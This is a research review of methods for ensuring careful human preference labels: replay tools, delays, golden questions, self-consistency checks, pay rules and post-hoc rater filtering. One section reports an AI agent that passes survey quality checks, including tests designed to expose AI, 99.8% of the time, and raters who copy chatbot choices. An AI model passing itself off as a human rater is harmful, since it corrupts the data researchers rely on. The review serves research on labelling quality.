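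In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of short videos in which a robot arm moves a can from a table to a bin. The participants then watched recordings of their own screens and described what they had been thinking. One had not noticed the can bump against the table. Others wanted to jump back to particular moments because they had trouble remembering one video while judging the other.

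Participants' standards also changed as they worked. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock the can over, because it would not be able to pick up a fallen can. After he saw the robot do so, he gave falls less weight. Several people could not tell whether the arm had taken a long path until they had seen many paths. Replaying a pair immediately would not correct these early labels, but asking about the early pairs again at the end might.

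Readers of long texts miss things too. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people compared pairs of chatbot answers whose text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. They skipped more words towards the end of each answer, and more in the answer they rejected (about 22 words) than in the one they chose (about 16). A rater could easily miss the warning about scorching in the candle-wax example if it came last.

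Participants re-read something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they eventually chose. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Participants decided for themselves whether to re-read, so a difficult pair could have caused both the back-and-forth reading and the disagreement. The study therefore doesn't show that making people re-read would improve their labels.

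### Tools for a second look

In *Video compression dataset and benchmark of learning-based video-quality metrics* (2022), crowdworkers compared two videos shown one after the other and could replay them. In *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), the videos looped automatically and viewers could not use the controls. Looping gives everyone another chance to catch what they missed, including people who wouldn't press a replay button because they don't suspect they missed anything.

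The raters in *VQ-Jarvis* (2026) saw both videos side by side and in sync, so they could compare the same moment in each. This suits two versions of one film but is less useful for videos of two robots that stumble at different times. A button that jumps to each stumble would help more there.

Researchers can enforce a minimum viewing time by locking the answer buttons. The *WorldJen* (2026) screen locks them for ten seconds, long enough for each clip to play at least once. Researchers can also display a message asking raters to reconsider, or repeat a pair later in the session, as in *VQ-Jarvis*. For text, *Tracing How Annotators Think* recommends asking raters questions about the last part of each answer.

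### The FARPLS trial

Lyu and colleagues built a labelling system, also called FARPLS, to deal with the problems they had seen. It shows two videos side by side, with a button that plays both together. Other buttons jump to key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can, and replay them in a loop. Charts show how the videos compare with the rest of the collection on their most unusual features, such as the length of the arm's path.

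The system also orders the pairs, starting with very different movements so that raters learn early what range to expect. It repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 pairs and after every ten from then on. Raters who give the same answer see an encouraging message, and those who change their answer see a suggestion to take a break and stay attentive.

In the trial, 42 people each judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. The researchers randomly assigned half of the people to FARPLS and half to a plain screen with two videos and a progress bar. The ratings in the table use seven-point scales.

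| Measure | Plain screen | FARPLS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.005 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | 0.002 |
| Mental load | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in own labels | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Ease of settling on criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.02 |
| Boredom | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.04 |
| Feeling that one may overlook details | 4.00 | 3.90 | 0.89 |

The gain in self-consistency was one more matching answer out of ten per person. Time per judgement rose from about 12 seconds to 16. The videos lasted up to eight seconds, so people with the plain screen often had time to do little more than watch once and decide.

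The last row suggests that people are poor judges of what they have missed. In interviews, 8 of the 21 people with the plain screen said they had not noticed the angle at which the robot held the can, and 7 had not noticed where it gripped. Yet the plain-screen group felt no more likely than the FARPLS group to have overlooked something. If raters use a replay button only when they suspect they missed something, they will therefore not use it in some of the cases where it would help.

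The trial can't show which part of FARPLS made the difference, because the key moments, charts, order and messages all changed together. It also didn't test whether the labels were correct. For example, the charts may have led some people to always choose the shorter path, which would make their answers more repeatable even if they cared more about something else. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels.

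The choice of repeats may have helped FARPLS too. Both systems drew each repeat at random from the pairs a rater had already judged, so early pairs were more likely to be repeated. On average, three to four of the ten repeats would come from the first 15 pairs. FARPLS had chosen some of those to be very different from each other, which probably made them easier to judge the same way twice.

A project could instead use the extra time to collect more labels with the plain screen. For a rough comparison, suppose that every changed answer in the trial came from random answering and that attention could lapse separately at each showing. Self-consistency is then ½ + θ²/2, where θ is the share of attentive answers, so θ was 0.76 with the plain screen and 0.88 with FARPLS. The number of labels needed to detect a small lead is proportional to 1/θ², so 100 FARPLS labels are worth about 134 plain ones.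 Raters could give 139 plain labels in the time it takes to give 100 FARPLS labels, so by this measure hiring more people to use the plain screen would do about as well. More raters would not help, however, if nearly all of them missed the same collision.

### Does more time improve answers?

Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowdworkers to rate the speech, the background noise and the overall quality of each audio clip, and made them listen again before each rating. They report that a single listen saved a lot of time but "significantly influences the result". They give no figures, so it is unclear how large the effect was or whether the extra listening made the ratings more accurate. Each replay came with a new question, so people were not simply checking an earlier answer. The test cost about twice as much as one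 with a single rating.

Survey researchers have tested forced delays. In *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down*, Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues (2014) randomly gave members of a Mexican survey panel either an ordinary questionnaire or one of three slower versions. They based the minimum time for each page on a reading speed of 250 words per minute. The first version locked the "next" button until the time was up, the second showed the question, the answers and the button one after the other, and the third revealed the text letter by letter.

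| Result | Ordinary | Locked button | Shown in blocks | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time (minutes) | 23 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Gave the same answer throughout at least one set of questions | 10.4% | 7.6% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Complained about speed | 8.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% | 40.5% |
| Dropped out | 34.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 31.3% |

Only the letter-by-letter version significantly reduced identical answers in these groups. Other measures of quality improved unevenly. Revilla and colleagues also tried adjusting the minimum time to each person's reading speed, which usually made it longer. With this adjustment, 47% of people given the locked button dropped out, compared with 30% of the matching control group. When so many people leave, any improvement in the remaining answers may come from losing impatient respondents. The locked button is the closest of these designs to the *WorldJen*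 timer, though ten seconds per pair is much less demanding than an extra ten minutes.

*Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) tested a message instead of a delay. People who answered in less than 350 milliseconds per word of the question saw a message that they had answered very quickly, and were asked whether they wanted to go back and reconsider. Across six randomised survey experiments, the message reduced later speeding by 10–24%. Showing it once worked about as well as showing it every time.

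The answers did not become more accurate overall. In the experiment that used simple arithmetic questions, 22.6% of people who could receive the message got at least six of the seven right, compared with 22.0% of the control group. Accuracy rose from 16% to 22% among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree. It fell slightly but not significantly among both more and less educated people, so the one positive result could easily be chance. People can slow down without thinking harder, so raters can wait for a timer without watching the video.

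### Are fast answers worse?

A fast answer may come from a careless rater or an easy pair. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for each item builds up, with random fluctuations, until the rater has enough to decide. If d is the better item's lead in score and c is the rater's caution (how much evidence she requires), then

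P(better item chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2cd))

average decision time = (c/d) × tanh(cd)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. If researchers ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains. The next table applies the formulas to invented values, with time in arbitrary units.

| Rater | Pair | Better item chosen | Average decision time |
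|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty (c = 1) | Close (d = 0.5) | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hasty (c = 1) | Clear (d = 1.5) | 95% | 0.60 |
| Cautious (c = 2) | Close (d = 0.5) | 88% | 3.05 |
| Cautious (c = 2) | Clear (d = 1.5) | 99.8% | 1.33 |

Each rater is faster and more accurate on the clear pair, but the cautious rater is slower and more accurate than the hasty one on both pairs. Removing the fastest answers would therefore discard the hasty rater's most accurate answers while keeping her less accurate ones. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is. The model applies only when raters look at the items, so it doesn't describe someone who clicks at random.

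The evidence roughly fits this picture. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked and corrected values suggested by an AI system. Right and wrong answers both took 55 seconds on average, but people who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate, though they also changed more values that were already correct. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, raters who disagreed with each other read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word), as one would expect if close pairs take longer.

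A steady pace doesn't prove that a rater read carefully either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To finish in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read more than 550 words a minute, even if the ratings took no time. The researchers kept one very fast rater's labels, partly because that person's pace hardly varied. A steady pace rules out rushing at the end, but the rater could have skimmed from the start. A few questions about how the stories ended would have been a better test.

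Any time limit has to suit the items. A few seconds per pair were enough for the very short clips used by Christiano and colleagues. In *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers took 5.4 minutes per pair to compare much longer Minecraft videos, answer several further questions and write down their reasons. The time it takes to play both clips once is a reasonable lower limit, though a rater who sees one robot fall in the first second may have good reason to stop watching.

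### Fatigue over a session

Raters usually get faster as they work, because of practice, fatigue or both. The three people who labelled tweets for *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) took about 20 seconds per tweet in training and less than 9 by the sixth batch. Their speed was almost unrelated to how well they agreed. But all three gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which may be a sign of fatigue that you couldn't detect from response times alone.

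Conrad and colleagues offer stronger evidence because, in one experiment, they randomly placed the same questions early or late in the survey. People sped through more of these questions when they came late. The message asking people to reconsider worked equally well in both positions, so tired people could still slow down when asked.

One precaution is to split the work into sessions. In *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024), listeners judged 160 items in four sessions of about 20 minutes, with short rests in between. Preference projects could also show pairs in random order and compare raters' self-consistency early and late in a session to check whether sessions are too long.

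### How to test a prompt to rewatch

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of asking raters to watch a preference pair again. Researchers could run one with the walking-robot clips, including pairs in which a brief stumble decides which clip is better under the rules. Every rater would have a replay button and give an initial answer. The researchers would randomly assign each rater to one of three conditions:

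- **No prompt:** the rater moves on to the next pair.
- **Rewatch:** the screen says "Please watch both clips again, then confirm or change your answer", and both clips replay.
- **Pause:** the clips disappear for the same length of time, and the rater can then confirm or change her answer.

The pause condition is necessary because a delay or a second chance to answer might help even without another viewing. The message should appear whether or not the first answer was right, or raters will learn to treat it as a hint.

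The main result would be the share of correct final answers on the stumble pairs. The researchers should also count answers that change from right to wrong, and compare how many people drop out of each condition. A week later, they could show some close pairs again, with the sides swapped and no message, to see whether rewatching had made answers more lasting.

Suppose rewatching raises accuracy from 80% to 85% (invented figures). Each condition would need about 900 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting this, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. If each rater judges 20 stumble pairs and the correlation between her results is 0.1, each condition would need about 2,600 answers, or 130 raters. The researchers should also compare rewatching with spending the same money on more raters who each watch once.

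## Checking attention while raters work

A rater can let two clips replay while she reads her email, and the label she then gives will look the same as a careful one. Researchers therefore plant checks among the ordinary pairs. The three main kinds are instructed-response checks, golden questions and repeated pairs.

### What each check catches

An instructed-response check tells the rater which answer to select. The candle-wax question might end with "To show that you are reading, choose Answer B." This catches raters who don't read the question. Passing it is only weak evidence that they compare the answers, because a rater can follow the instruction without looking at either one.

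A golden question has a known answer but doesn't tell the rater what it is, so the rater has to compare the items. It also catches people who read the question and then guess, and people who misunderstood the task. A repeated pair doesn't need a known answer, so it can be used for questions of taste. It catches raters who change their answers for whatever reason.

A rater who clicks at random passes a two-choice check half the time. A rater who wants to save effort can pass more often than that, and a careful rater can fail.

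| Check | Shortcut that passes | How a careful rater can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response check | Scanning each page for the words "attention check" | Treating the sentence as part of the material to judge |
| Golden question | Judging by the first line, or learning the answer from other raters | Disagreeing with the researchers' answer |
| Repeated pair | Remembering the first answer, or always choosing the longer item | Changing her mind about a close pair |

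A rater who always chooses the longer item will pass a check that repeats a pair, even if the sides are swapped. Golden questions will catch her if the shorter item is clearly better in some of them. A large stock of golden questions makes it harder for raters to share answers. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred, because raters can exploit a small set.

### Golden questions against instructed checks

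In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues compared two of these checks on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person had to choose the safer answer in nine pairs of chatbot answers to risky requests, such as how to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. Two of the nine pairs were checks. For 45 people, both were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus of half that amount by passing both checks.

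The researchers used the other seven pairs to measure accuracy, which they defined as agreement with the label recorded in the dataset. To avoid doubtful labels, they kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded answer more than a 90% chance of being preferred.

| Check | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
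| Instructed-response checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated the raters better than instructed checks did, which Liu and colleagues attribute to golden questions looking like ordinary pairs. A rater who recognises an instructed check can concentrate on it and rush through everything else. She can't pick out a golden question this way, so she is more likely to treat it as she treats the ordinary pairs.

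Golden questions also test the same skill as the ordinary pairs. Someone who reads every word but has an unusual idea of "safer" will do badly on both but pass an instructed check. So part of the larger gap may come from differences in understanding or opinion rather than attention.

Both instructed checks were also flawed. In one, about using social media to upset a former partner, the added sentence was an instruction to choose the answer that explained how to do it. The main instruction on the screen was to choose the safer answer, so a careful rater could fail by following it. In the other, the answer named in the added sentence was also the safer one, so a rater could pass without noticing that sentence.

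The result is suggestive at best. The two gaps differ by about four points, but with 45 people in each group and seven ordinary pairs per person, the standard error of that difference is about five points, even with the most favourable split between passes and failures. The experiment gives a plausible reason to prefer golden questions, but measuring their advantage would require a much larger experiment.

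People who failed a check also gave useful labels. If raters always matched the recorded label when paying attention and chose at random otherwise, the 81.1% accuracy of those who failed would mean they paid attention to 62% of the pairs. People who passed both golden questions would have paid attention to 84%.

### Letting a reward model choose the questions

Writing good golden questions by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues select them from the pairs awaiting labels. A reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability P that people prefer the first. The certainty of the pair is

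c = 2 × |P − ½|

Certainty is 0 when the model predicts an even split and close to 1 when it predicts that nearly all raters will agree. A lead of 3 points gives a certainty of 0.91. The researchers take the pairs with the highest certainty and suggest that human experts remove any doubtful ones. Both golden questions in the Prolific experiment had a probability above 0.9999, which requires a lead of more than 9 points.

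They tested the method by comparing a reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most of the datasets, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded preferences for the 10% of pairs where it was most certain. Two other reward models gave similar results.

Liu and colleagues want golden questions to have answers that are certain and to resemble the ordinary pairs. These aims conflict, because the pairs with the most certain answers are the least typical. In both golden questions from the experiment, the first sentence of each response shows which response is safer, so a rater who reads only first sentences would pass.

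The method could also favour raters who agree with the reward model. If the model has wrongly learned that longer answers are nearly always better, it will be most confident about pairs with one long and one short answer, and it will mark the long one as correct. Careful raters who prefer short answers will then fail the check. If the project drops them, the next reward model will learn a stronger bias towards long answers from the remaining labels.

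The Prolific experiment could not have revealed this problem, because a reward model had filtered the ordinary pairs too. A rater whose idea of safety didn't match the model's scores would have looked inaccurate on both kinds of pair.

Researchers can build golden questions from pairs in which one response has a defect that anyone would recognise, such as answering a different question. They can also ask people with different views to check each expected answer, and withdraw any question that many otherwise reliable raters fail.

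### Setting the pass mark

If a rater gets each golden question right with probability q, independently of the others, her chance of getting at least k out of n right is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. The table applies this to three invented raters. The middle one attends to 70% of items, always gets those right and flips a coin on the rest, so she is right 85% of the time.

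| Rater | Right on each question | At least 8 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 | All 10 | At least 36 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| Attends to 70% of items | 85% | 82% | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| Careful | 95% | 98.8% | 91% | 60% | 95% |

A pass mark of eight out of ten keeps out nearly all raters who guess at random and very few careful ones. In a crowd of 950 careful raters and 50 guessers, it would reject about 11 careful raters and let through about three guessers. Requiring a perfect score would catch those three but reject about 381 careful raters.

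Ten questions are too few to identify a rater who attends to 70% of items, because she passes the eight-out-of-ten test 82% of the time. Forty questions with a pass mark of 36 reduce her chance of passing to 26%, and 95% of careful raters still pass. Researchers can spread the forty over several sessions to keep golden questions a small share of the work, and should place some late in each session. The formula treats lapses as independent, but a tired rater may stop paying attention for twenty pairs in a row.

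If the answer key is wrong for one of the ten golden questions, the share of careful raters who score below the eight-out-of-ten mark rises from about 1% to 7%.

The Prolific experiment required raters to answer both checks correctly. Under that rule, a coin-flipper passes 25% of the time, the 70% rater passes 72% of the time and a careful rater fails 10% of the time. Both of its groups must therefore have contained a mix of careful and careless raters, which would make the measured accuracy gaps smaller than the true differences between careful and careless raters.

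### Repeated pairs or expert audits

Many companies monitor raters by asking an expert to judge a sample of the same pairs. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare this with monitoring by self-consistency. The formula for agreement with an expert is the earlier one for self-consistency, ½ + θ(1 − δ)/2, with c in place of 1 − δ:

agreement with an expert = ½ + θc/2

Here c measures how strongly the attentive raters and the expert lean the same way, and is different from the certainty above. It is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p and pₑ are the probabilities that an attentive rater and the expert, respectively, prefer the first answer. As before, θ is the probability that a rater is attentive, and δ measures how much attentive raters waver.

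In a hypothetical project, attentive raters and experts would both split 80 to 20 on every pair, so c is 0.36. Attentive raters waver slightly, with δ = 0.1.

| Rater | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with herself |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attentive | 68% | 95% |
| Attends to 70% of items | 63% | 82% |

The expert's labels barely distinguish the two raters, because differences in taste hide the lapses. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction, researchers would need about 840 labels from the expert or about 55 repeated pairs.

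Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from real datasets. In three of the four they examined, even an ideal expert who knew the true share of people preferring each answer would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater. In the fourth, most pairs had a clear winner, so far fewer checks were enough. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company would have to audit several hundred of them. It could instead hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check their work.

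Repeated pairs have an advantage only if attentive people rarely change their choices. The ten participants who judged chatbot answers again after three days repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were fully attentive both times, 1 − δ was 0.36, the same as c in the example, and repeated pairs would be no more informative than comparison with the expert. People repeat more of their choices when they see the pairs again within an hour, partly because they remember what they chose. Before setting a pass mark, a project should measure how often raters it trusts repeat their answers after the interval the check will use.

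### Paying for passed checks

Liu and colleagues also analyse how to tie pay to self-consistency. They assume that a rater weighs money against effort when choosing how attentive to be, and that the company sees only the results of n checks. Under the simplest rule, the rater earns a base amount plus a bonus if their answers match on at least k of the n repeated pairs. Under a proportional rule, pay rises with every match.

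Suppose a rater never wavers and can earn up to $1 extra. The table shows what she would earn on average under invented pay rules.

| Pay rule | Full attention | Attention to 70% of items | Reward for extra attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for at least 8 matches out of 10 | $1.00 | $0.82 | $0.18 |
| $1 for at least 80 matches out of 100 | $1.00 | $0.93 | $0.07 |
| 1 cent for each match out of 100 | $1.00 | $0.85 | $0.15 |

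More checks make the bonus rule less effective here. With 100 repeated pairs, a rater at 85% self-consistency is unlikely to score below the 80% pass mark, so she can put in less effort. As the number of checks grows, the company has to move the pass mark closer to the standard it wants.

In general, the company's loss from not being able to observe attention directly shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows. The loss is proportional to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus rule and to 1/n under the best proportional rule, and no pay rule can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. These rates apply to large numbers of checks, so they don't show which rule is better for ten. Liu and colleagues add in their paper on golden questions that proportional pay gives the company less control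 over the level of attention a rater settles on.

Neither paper tests whether a bonus makes people more careful. Everyone in the Prolific experiment could earn one, so there was no group without a bonus for comparison. The theory also assumes that inattentive raters answer at random, but a real rater could earn a self-consistency bonus by writing down her answers. This is harder if she doesn't know which pairs will be repeated.

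### Checks in a large project

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes the checks used for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries. Raters chose the best of four chatbot answers and followed descriptive instructions to rely only on their own opinion. The labelling company paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

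All raters first completed ten training tasks, each a conversation with several choices. Attention tests made up 9.4% of these tasks. In one test, the user asked for an essay for a school science project, and only one answer was an essay. The others were a recipe, a joke and a response about booking a Mediterranean cruise. This kind of golden question suits a descriptive task because no reasonable difference in values would lead someone to choose the recipe.

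The project removed raters who failed two or more tests. It also held back each group of 500 raters until the group had passed at least 85% of its tests. Each rater did ten tasks in training and would have seen only about one test on average, so the individual rule could rarely have removed anyone at that stage. The group rule was also lenient, because someone clicking at random passes a test with four options 25% of the time. A group in which one person in five clicked at random could still reach 85% if everyone else passed.

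Written explanations were a stricter check. During training, raters had to explain every choice, and auditors graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. A group could move on only if at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. In the main phase, raters explained 28% of their choices. The project removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have written them with AI tools. Altogether, it removed more than 350 raters for failing several checks.

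Explanations show whether a rater looked at the answers without requiring her to agree with anyone. But they take time to write and read, and they favour people who write well. Raters in all five countries had to write theirs in English so that the auditors could assess them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the preferences may therefore not represent people who speak no English. Excluding them can change the results as well as the quality of the labels.

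### When researchers do not control the questions

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from ordinary users by occasionally showing them two answers and asking which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that golden questions and repeated pairs don't work here, because users write their own questions and the company can't make them judge the same pair twice.

One proposed method compares answers from two models, one known to be stronger. A fully attentive user might choose the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, for example, while someone clicking at random would choose it 50% of the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their past votes and keeps the labels of those who score highly.

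It would take about 60 votes to tell those two users apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction, and many people won't give that many. As with votes on a single pair, the votes alone can't show whether a user is inattentive or just has different taste. Cai and Li therefore assume that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often, and suggest estimating this rate from a few tens of expert labels. Under that assumption, a careful user who likes the weaker model's style looks inattentive.

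### Raters who pass and still disagree

Raters who pass attention checks may still disagree on the pairs being studied. For *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) recruited 310 people in the United States through Prolific, all with approval ratings of at least 99%. Each read ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive one in each pair. Two further pairs served as attention checks, each setting a highly ranked argument against a deliberately damaged one. Participants received $4, plus $1 if they passed both checks.

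Of the 310 participants, 292 passed both checks, and removing duplicate submissions left 288. Two participants who judged the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118.

Random answering is unlikely to explain why raters agreed only 56% of the time. If they all had the same taste and disagreed only because they sometimes answered at random, they would have to be attentive on just 35% of pairs to agree that rarely. Such raters would pass both checks about 45% of the time, but 94% of the participants did. Participants may have read the checks more carefully than other pairs, or skimmed well enough to notice a damaged argument but too quickly to compare two good ones. Otherwise, the remaining disagreement comes from taste, different ideas of "persuasive", or pairs that are nearly equal.

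A smaller study shows that disagreement can depend on the question. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight German speakers to label hostility towards immigrants in TikTok comments, and kept the six who passed a 50-comment qualification test. Agreement (alpha) was 0.49 in a pilot and 0.43 in the main round. The raters agreed more on whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was hostile (0.43 to 0.49). Two raters agreed more than 90% of the time on clear-cut topics and 56–69% of the time on contested ones. These are labels of single comments, not preferences. But the same people gave both the high and low figures, so a stricter attention check would not have removed the difference.

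### Checks can change the answers

A check may also affect how people approach later questions. In 2015, David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz reported that people who took an instructed check before a set of trick reasoning questions did better on them than people who took it afterwards. Taking the check first seems to have made them look for traps.

This extra care could make preference labels better or worse. A rater who expects traps may notice a factual error she would otherwise miss. She may also read a casual answer more suspiciously than a real user would and mark it down for a minor flaw. Golden questions should make raters less wary than this if they aren't recognised, though telling raters that a bonus depends on hidden checks may make them wary too. Researchers can measure the effect by showing the check early to half of the raters and late to the other half, then comparing their labels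 on the same pairs.

### Answers from AI agents

All these checks were designed to catch careless people, and a capable AI system can pass them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes an AI agent he built to complete surveys on its own. It passed a broad set of quality checks 99.8% of the time, including instruction-following checks, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that an AI can do but most people can't, so completing one is a sign of AI. AI models have improved considerably since then.

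Researchers disagree about how many answers on crowd platforms actually come from such agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a letter that Westwood's paper and two 2026 follow-ups, one by Westwood and Frederick, overstate the danger and confuse different risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the letter. One of the letter's authors works for Prolific, which has an interest in the answer, and another used to advise the company.

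Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of chatbot infiltration so far. Two of the study's authors also work for Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who was not involved, called the analysis "rigorous", but said that the broader problem includes organised human fraud and people who use chatbots to write their answers. The study's finding is compatible with Westwood's, since Westwood showed what an agent can do and the later study looked for evidence that people were already using agents in this way.

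Preference labelling may be more exposed to chatbot use than ordinary surveys are. It can pay well, the work is repetitive, and a rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. That rater would do unusually well on the usual checks. A chatbot will notice if one answer is a recipe when the prompt asked for an essay, and it can answer repeated pairs consistently and write a plausible reason for each choice.

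Comparing raters with one another might not expose someone who copies an AI model's choices. In the persuasion study, Bamberger and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority of raters on 72% of pairs. On average, only 65% of the human raters sided with the majority, so a rater who copied the model would have looked more typical than most people. If the aim is to learn what people prefer, these labels would be worse than random ones, because they push every result towards the model's choices, while random labels only add noise.

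Researchers who need human judgements have to check who is doing the work as well as the answers. A platform can verify identities and limit each person to one account, but a verified person can still use a chatbot. For a small set of especially important labels, researchers could supervise raters as they work and check that no other program is open.

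## Removing raters afterwards and what removal changes

Some careless raters pass every attention check, and visitors to a public voting site may never see one. After collecting the labels, researchers can still remove raters whose answers look random, but this also changes whose opinions the data represent.

### Comparing each rater with the fitted scores

The simplest way to judge raters is to fit scores to all the labels, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and count how often each rater chose the higher-scoring item. A rater who clicks at random will choose it in about half of her pairs. Researchers should leave a rater's labels out of the fit when they judge her, because her labels pull the scores towards her choices.

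Suppose attentive raters choose the higher-scoring item 80% of the time (an invented figure). Researchers would then need about 25 labels per rater to tell an attentive rater from a coin-flipper with a 5% risk of error in either direction. A rater who attends to 70% of items and guesses on the rest would choose the higher-scoring item 71% of the time. Researchers would need about 240 labels to tell her from an attentive rater, so in a small project this method finds only the worst raters.

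Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, point out that a single careless vote often looks the same as an honest but unusual opinion. They suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the chatbots with other people's, since people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which chatbots are better. This works only for people who vote many times.

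### Improbable votes

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about the voting site now called Arena, describes a test for voters who keep making unlikely choices. Each new vote gets a p-value based on earlier votes on the same two models:

p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high as the new one) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

Suppose 9 of 100 earlier voters chose the weaker model, and the software codes a vote for it as 1 and a vote for the stronger model as 0. A new vote for the weaker model has a p-value of 10/101, or about 0.10. A vote for the stronger model has a p-value of 1, so it never looks suspicious.

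The test then combines the evidence from all of a person's votes into M = −2 Σ ln p, and flags anyone whose M exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of votes. It runs at five random points in the first 100 votes, so that a cheat cannot prepare for it. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature, uses the same method.

In the example, each vote for the weaker model adds 4.6 to M. At the stricter of the two settings the Arena researchers tried, the threshold after ten votes is 35, so the test flags only people who have chosen the weaker model at least eight times. Someone voting at random does that about 5% of the time. If the two models are evenly matched, each vote adds at most 1.4, while the threshold is always more than twice the number of votes, so the test can't flag anyone. The test is better at finding people who persistently vote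 against the crowd than people who vote at random.

The Arena researchers tried the test on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless questions, such as "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the first group and one ordinary user. The 12 it missed in the first group did not always behave abnormally.

Thirteen right out of 14 sounds reassuring, but half of the people in this trial were anomalous. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 voters are. At the same rates, the test would flag 26 of them and 38 of the 950 ordinary voters, so most of the people it flagged would be innocent. (The rate for ordinary voters rests on one person in 25, so it could easily be much lower or higher.)

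### Always clicking on the left

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are innocent, averaged over many uses of a test. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to hold this rate near a chosen level, 10% in this case, without knowing how many raters are bad. The method looks for position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of the side it is on. Some raters always click on one side to finish quickly, and others do it only when they're tired or the pair is confusing.

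In their model, a rater's answer to a pair is

answer = score of the left item − score of the right item + γ + random error

where γ is the rater's position bias. It is zero for most people and positive for someone who favours the left. The method fits the scores and the biases together, under a penalty that at first keeps every γ at zero. As the penalty relaxes, the raters with the strongest evidence of bias enter the model first.

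To decide where to stop, the method gives each rater's variable an artificial twin with similar correlations but no real effect on the answers. An unbiased rater is equally likely to enter before or after her twin, so the number of twins that enter early indicates how many unbiased raters probably entered by chance. If 30 raters and three twins have passed the cutoff, about three of the 30 raters are probably unbiased.

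Xu and colleagues simulated 100 unbiased and 50 biased raters. The method found 48 to 50 of the biased raters on average, and 10–13% of the raters it flagged were unbiased. They also had 94 volunteers judge which of two photographs showed the older person. The method flagged 17 volunteers, and correcting for their bias moved several closely ranked photographs nearer to the true order of age.

Counting left and right clicks would be easier, but it can mislead. In a task that asked which of two texts was harder to read, raters 57 and 69 each judged six pairs and chose the left text every time. Rater 57's choices matched the overall ranking on five pairs and rater 69's on three, and the method flagged only rater 69. If the software places texts at random, the harder text will be on the left in all six pairs for about one rater in 64. The task had 346 raters, so if each had judged six pairs,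 about five would have been right to choose left every time.

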